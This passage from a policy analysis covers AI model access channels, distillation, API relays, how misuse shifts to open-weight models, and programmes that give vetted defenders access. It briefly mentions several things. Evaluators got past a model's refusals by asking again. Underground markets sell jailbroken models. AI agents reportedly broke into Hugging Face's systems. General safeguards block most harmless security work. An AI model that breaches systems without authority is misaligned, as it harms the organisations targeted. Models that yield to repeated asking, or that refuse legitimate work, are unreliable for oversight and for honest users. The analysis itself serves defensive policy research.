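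Others doubt that sanctions are fair or would work. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) objects that the US government defends American developers who train on other people's writing but condemns Chinese developers who train on American models' answers. An article in Lawfare argues that these measures restrict supply but do not affect the subsidies that Chinese cities offer AI developers. China could also retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, as *The Case for Imposing Costs* acknowledges.

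The US government has been cautious so far. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July, but by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a later, milder bill that would have federal officials write guidance on these attacks.

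### China's rules on exports and relays

China's proposed export controls distinguish more clearly between a model and access to it. The draft, issued on 16 October 2026, covers 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would control deploying a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners' use of it through a website, app or API. It would also exempt technology that developers have already published through open-source releases or papers. If Alibaba installed a restricted Qwen model in a Singapore data centre, it could need a licence, but a customer in Singapore could use the same model on servers in China without one. Downloads of Qwen models that Alibaba has already published would not be controlled.

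China's 2023 rules, which require many AI services to register and pass a security assessment, cover only services offered to the Chinese public. They could therefore apply to a relay, but not to a developer that buys from it for its own research.

An October commentary in China's Legal Daily (法治日报), *向AI账号共享灰色交易说“不”*, urged regulators to punish people who sell AI accounts in bulk, run unauthorized relays or resell API keys. It argued that the trade undermines developers' prices and exposes customers' prompts and documents to theft. The commentary has no legal force, but it shows that Chinese authorities would have domestic reasons to act against relays even if they rejected every American accusation about distillation.

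### Should the seller pay when access leaks?

Except for sanctions, these laws don't penalize a seller simply because access it sold reached the wrong person. According to a congressional report quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, brokers and service providers treat violations as "a tolerable cost of doing business". One remedy would be a law imposing a tobacco-style charge of a fixed sum for each account found supplying a relay.

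The charge would do the most good if it fell on the company that runs the model. Anthropic can compare accounts and close them on its own service, and AWS can do the same on Bedrock. A charge on the reseller alone would fall on a company that never sees the prompts. Anthropic or AWS could pass part of the charge on to a reseller that had skipped agreed checks.

A flat charge could also discourage companies from looking for relays, because each one they found would cost them money. The law could waive the charge for accounts that a company finds and reports, and impose it in full for those that outsiders find. An investigator could buy access from a relay, send a prompt containing a unique phrase, and ask the developer or cloud provider which account the prompt came through. This would work only if the developer or provider kept the text of prompts, so it would conflict with zero data retention.

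Small resellers would suffer most if providers passed the charge on. Suppose the charge is $10,000 and investigators find one customer in 200 supplying a relay each year. A cloud provider with 200,000 customers would expect to pay about $10 million, or $50 per customer, and could add that to its prices. A reseller with 200 customers would also expect to pay $50 per customer, but if cases were independent, it would have about an 8% chance of owing $30,000 or more. Many small resellers would have to buy insurance or leave the business.

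A channel with fewer resellers would be easier to supervise. But the remaining resellers would have a reason to refuse students, new companies and customers in countries where identity documents are hard to check, and some of those refused would turn to relays. A cap based on each reseller's revenue would protect small firms but give them less reason to be careful.

The charge makes no sense for open-weight models. Their developers have no accounts to close and can't withdraw a copy, so making them pay for every forbidden use would amount to banning publication. Developers in other countries could ignore the charge and keep publishing. Exempting open-weight models would avoid this, but it would make closed models relatively more expensive and push some customers toward models that nobody monitors. The case for a charge is therefore strongest for closed models with dangerous abilities that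 open-weight models don't yet have.

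## Do authorized channels reduce misuse?

Rules that make sellers more careful are worthwhile only if they reduce AI misuse. The number of accounts sellers close doesn't measure that reduction, because a fraudster who loses access to Claude may be writing the same phishing emails with a downloaded model the next day. Evaluating a channel requires knowing how much misuse stops and how much moves to another route.

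### A simple model of displacement

The net fall in misuse is the product of three shares:

net fall = (share of misuse that passes through the channel) × (share of that misuse stopped there) × (share of the stopped misuse that finds no substitute)

The figures in these two examples are invented. If 60% of AI-assisted phishing passes through authorized channels, sellers stop half of that, and 30% of what they stop never resumes elsewhere, AI-assisted phishing falls by 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 9%. The reduction can be larger for an ability with few substitutes, such as finding serious flaws in well-tested software. If 90% of its misuse passes through authorized channels, sellers again stop half, and 80% of what they stop never resumes elsewhere, misuse falls by 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 36%.

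Better enforcement also reduces misuse more where substitutes are scarce. If sellers stopped three quarters of the misuse instead of half, phishing would fall by 13.5% instead of 9%, and attacks on well-tested software would fall by 54% instead of 36%.

Misuse through a relay counts toward the first share if the relay actually uses the developer's model. Relays mainly lower the second share, because banning one of a relay's accounts doesn't stop the relay's users.

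The model counts every act of misuse equally, although one attack on a power grid could do more harm than thousands of phishing emails. It also treats substitutes as equal to the original. A criminal who moves to a weaker AI model may fail more often, so harm can fall even if nobody gives up.

### How much misuse passes through the channels?

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the first share, but threat reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show that it is well above zero. They describe state-backed hackers using ordinary accounts, other hackers pooling accounts through relays, and distillers operating thousands of fraudulent accounts.

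These reports can't show what fraction of misuse such cases represent, because each developer mostly sees what happens on its own service. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes this point about Anthropic's first year of threat data. More sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or another provider to avoid being watched, so the data probably understate what the most capable attackers do.

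Detected cases can overstate the share of misuse that involves closed models. Suppose 1,000 criminals use AI, half through closed models and half with open-weight models on their own machines. Developers catch 20% of the first group, or 100 people. Police and security firms link 2% of the second group, or ten people, to a particular model. Closed models would then account for 91% of the known cases but only half of the actual ones.

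Victims' reports can alert Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) to attacks that no AI developer detected. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes the NCSC's 24 November warning that, since September, organisations in several sectors had reported attacks by people using AI agents to run software originally written for testing defences. The NCSC linked the lower cost of such attacks to the wide availability of this software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

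Open models are outside every authorized channel, but illegal resellers often depend on accounts with the developers. The NCSC did not say how many of the attacks used each. It said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave them no new abilities. For attacks like these, the third share is probably low, because an attacker who loses one model doesn't need an especially good replacement.

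Attacks might have risen more if anyone could have bought the strongest models without safeguards, so the rise doesn't prove that channels have failed. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) offers some indirect evidence that restrictions used to help. Researchers told Axios in July that three barriers had kept criminals from adopting AI: restricted access, high costs and little reason to change tactics. They thought all three were beginning to fall, partly because underground markets now sell jailbroken models, custom models and hacking services that use AI. A criminal who can't set up an open-weight model can pay someone who has already done it.

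### How long do closed models stay ahead?

For the most dangerous abilities, the third share depends largely on how soon an open-weight model matches them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in general ability on 3 December. The best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka compared only publicly available models and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

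Open-weight models appear to be further behind in hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking weak encryption, the model did about as well as closed models released four months earlier.

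The institute also gave the models a simulated company network of about 20 computers to break into. The full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations than short tasks. No one defended the simulated networks, so the results don't show how either model would do against an alert security team.

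AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so a gap of four to seven months suggested that open-weight models were catching up. But Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, found that the gap was no smaller in October for the newer GLM-5.3. They used a different index at the research organisation Epoch AI, so we can't tell from the two results whether the gap has grown. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

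An average gap also can't predict when open-weight models will match a particular advance. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. The institute warns that its results don't show whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

Once an open-weight model catches up, its users face few obstacles. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. Open-weight models are also cheaper. One long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro was noticeably worse, though, and got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker closed model seven months older.

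An article in Lawfare argues that freely available models have caught up with closed models enough to be extremely useful to attackers. Its example is Kimi 2.5, released in January 2026, which did well on structured security tasks compared with closed models released one or two months earlier. But it was worse at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities, the ability developers most want to keep from criminals. The example therefore supports a low third share for routine hacking and a higher one for finding new flaws.

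The security expert Bruce Schneier predicts in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* that companies' safeguards will eventually fail because people will be able to run capable models on their own computers. OpenAI also expects advanced hacking ability to spread beyond a few American companies before long, and Anthropic said much the same when it announced Mythos Preview. Both argue that restricting access still helps because defenders can use the time before others catch up.

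In the invented example above, misuse fell by 36% while substitutes were scarce. If a good open-weight model cut the third share from 0.8 to 0.3, misuse would fall by only 13.5%. The reduction would probably shrink further as more criminals used the open-weight model from the start, which would also lower the first share.

### Programmes for approved defenders

The narrowest authorized channels give defenders abilities that developers withhold from the public. Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 by giving Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. In June it added about 150 more in 15 countries, according to CyberScoop. The new members included companies in energy, water, health care and communications. Around the same time, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong and precise enough to release such a model generally, and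 that to its knowledge no other developer did either.

Anthropic has since accepted less precise safeguards on the models it sells to everyone. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), it acknowledges that these safeguards block most cybersecurity work, harmless or not. They probably raise the second share considerably, but they would be hard to justify without approval programmes, which give defenders a way around them.

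In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate programme that had loosened safeguards on its other models for security teams. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the combined programme's three tiers in detail. In the table, "penetration testing" means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
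|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, writing exploits and other attack tools | Testing critical systems such as power grids and flight systems |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Main evidence | Identity or business registration, and a description of the work | Proof of the team's experience, such as certified testers, an accreditation or credit for finding a flaw | Authority to test such systems, and a reason why Red Team Access is not enough |
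| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government |

Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. It also tries to prevent diversion. An organisation in the lowest tier must replace its API keys at least every seven days, so a thief can't sell access through a stolen key for long. From 15 December, it can't use long-lived keys at all. If a customer on Anthropic's own API platform exceeds its limit on users in the upper two tiers, all of its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. But for many of the required security measures, applicants only have to attest that they comply, so a careless firm could gain access by overstating its security.

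The programme's strictest rules concern downstream parties. Suppose the hospital hires a security firm to test its drug chatbot. The firm needs one approval for its own use of Claude and another for the service it sells. Its staff may use the model and give the hospital a report they have reviewed, but the hospital can't prompt the model or see its raw answers. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model, but not yet for products that let customers prompt it. A firm that serves customers without approval can lose its place in the programme.

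Users who reach Claude through another company's platform can apply for the lower two tiers, but they have to apply directly to Anthropic. In effect, Anthropic doesn't rely on resellers to pass on its safety conditions. This avoids the weaknesses of a long distribution chain, but Anthropic could hardly examine every user of every Claude product this way.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is open to a wider range of users. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that individuals can verify their identity on a website, while companies apply through an OpenAI representative. Both then get models that refuse fewer security requests. Customers can ask for higher tiers, which include the more permissive GPT-5.4-Cyber, but OpenAI first gave that model to a limited group of security companies and researchers. OpenAI says approved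 users still may not steal data, create malware or test systems without permission. Participants include US Bank and the security company Zscaler, and OpenAI gave the British and American government institutes access so they could test the model's abilities and safeguards.

Biology has a similar but less documented arrangement. TrustList's software directory entry *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a Life Sciences Verification Program that lets approved organisations use a version of Claude without Fable's biology safeguards. Substitutes may be scarcer in biology than in hacking, but AISI tested only hacking and warns against applying its results to other fields.

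### What the programmes have achieved

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total, about a quarter, have so far been rated high or critical severity. The partners' figure comes from a survey of a limited number of them, and Anthropic, which sells the model, expects the true impact to be at least five times as high.

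Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. By May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) was describing the speed of checking, reporting and patching as the main limit on progress. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The company began offering on-site engineers to operators of power grids and water systems, and free regular scans to open-source projects.

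These results also don't show how many attacks Anthropic prevented by keeping everyone else out, only that approved users did a lot of useful work. Researchers could estimate the number better by following a sample of the 33,000 serious flaws and recording how many were fixed before an attacker used them. The head start was valuable if attackers independently discovered many of the same flaws soon afterwards, but restricting the model made less difference to any flaws they wouldn't have found for years.

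### What restriction costs honest users

Verification reduces privacy. Individuals who apply to Anthropic's programme must pass the kind of identity check it already uses for flagged accounts. Anthropic also requires members' data to be retained, which is a problem for penetration testers because their prompts may describe flaws that a client has not yet fixed. Anthropic's retention exemptions, and later its system of customer-held records, can reduce this problem for some organisations. Independent researchers have fewer options, one of which is to run an open-weight model privately, where no developer can see the prompts.

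Approval also leaves out some people who would use the model well. CISA, the US government's cyber-defence agency, reportedly got full access to Mythos Preview only in June, about two months after Glasswing began (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, citing unnamed sources). The EU's equivalent, ENISA, was still negotiating its terms that month, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*. A small testing firm without a recognised credential must have been registered for at least a year and employ two certified testers, so two talented graduates who start a company today would have to wait to use the model for authorized attacks.

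Anthropic has reduced this problem by letting more people apply and by aiming to decide the simplest cases in two days. Defenders it refuses can still benefit from its partners' work. When a partner fixes a flaw in a widely used operating system, a hospital in an unsupported country can install the same update. But nobody will look for flaws in software that only that hospital uses.

Open-weight models can help people whom a channel excludes. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that defences that stop one attack can later stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a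 hospital can. Both can be right, since a software company with skilled engineers gains from any capable model, while a hospital that takes months to install an update mainly needs attackers to be slower.

Another drawback is that approval gives power to a few companies and one government. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies, and the US government helps to decide who may test critical systems. In June Anthropic needed the government's permission to restore selected organisations' access to Mythos (Moon (2026), in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). An electricity company in another country could therefore lose its best defensive tool because of a decision made in Washington. OpenAI says it wants to use objective criteria for access, which would make arbitrary refusals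 easier to recognise. Applicants would be better protected if they could also appeal to someone other than the developer.

Restricting access has not obviously raised the price of the models. Mythos Preview was expensive at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, although Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits for the partners and other participants. TrustList gives the prices of Mythos 5.2 as $8 and $40, the same as for Fable 5.2, which the public can buy. Approved users do have to meet other requirements, including better security, paperwork and perhaps certified staff. Competition from open-weight models should also hold prices down. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes an open-weight model that scored two points below Fable 5 on a general index at 30% of the price.

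Some people who fail the checks, or don't want to take them, will buy from relays, which already charge less than the official price. Each honest customer who moves to a relay would cost the developer revenue and make attackers who share the relay's accounts harder to notice. A rule that drives away many honest users can therefore reduce the share of misuse that a developer stops. This is why strict checks make more sense for a tool that writes exploits than for ordinary programming help. Anthropic lets anyone use its general models to review code or fix known flaws without joining the programme.

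### How researchers could measure the effect

To estimate the first share, researchers need cases that don't come from AI developers. Police and incident response firms could take a random sample of attacks and look for evidence of which model the attacker used and how they accessed it. Servers seized from attackers sometimes contain API keys, prompts or copies of a model. Investigators would find no evidence in many cases, and they should report how many, because the use of an open-weight model on a private machine is hardest to detect.

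Estimating the second share requires developers, clouds and resellers to count users as well as accounts. If a company closes 1,000 accounts and 700 of the owners are back within a month, it has stopped at most 300 people. Companies would have to compare identity documents or payment details to recognise someone who returns through another service, which would reduce users' privacy.

The third share is the hardest to measure because it requires following misuse after it leaves the channel. One approach is to compare attacks before and after a developer tightens its rules. Suppose investigators see 500 AI-assisted attacks a month, of which 200 use one developer's models. After a new rule, that number falls to 120, but attacks using other models rise from 300 to 350. The developer could truthfully report a 40% fall, but total attacks have fallen only 6%, from 500 to 470, because 50 of the 80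 attacks it blocked were carried out with other models instead. The three shares are therefore 0.4 (200 of 500), 0.4 (80 of 200) and 0.375 (30 of 80).

This calculation assumes that nothing else changed. If attacks using other models were already increasing by 50 a month, the stopped attacks may not have moved to those models at all, in which case the rule prevented all 80. Researchers would need several months of figures from before the rule, and preferably a comparison with a kind of misuse that the rule didn't affect. Webster and colleagues' study of gun-dealer stings used a similar comparison between cities.

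The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June is a poor test of whether authorized channels reduce misuse. Although access ended for everyone within hours, the public had been able to use Fable for only three days, so few criminals could have come to depend on it. OpenAI's approval rule for intermediaries is a better test because it has a known starting date and affects some routes to OpenAI's models much more than others. If OpenAI approves intermediaries at different times, researchers could compare misuse through approved intermediaries with misuse through those still waiting. They could also check whether the prices and traffic of relays rise as unapproved services close. OpenAI and the intermediaries would have to share their records from before November, including the number of users each had banned.
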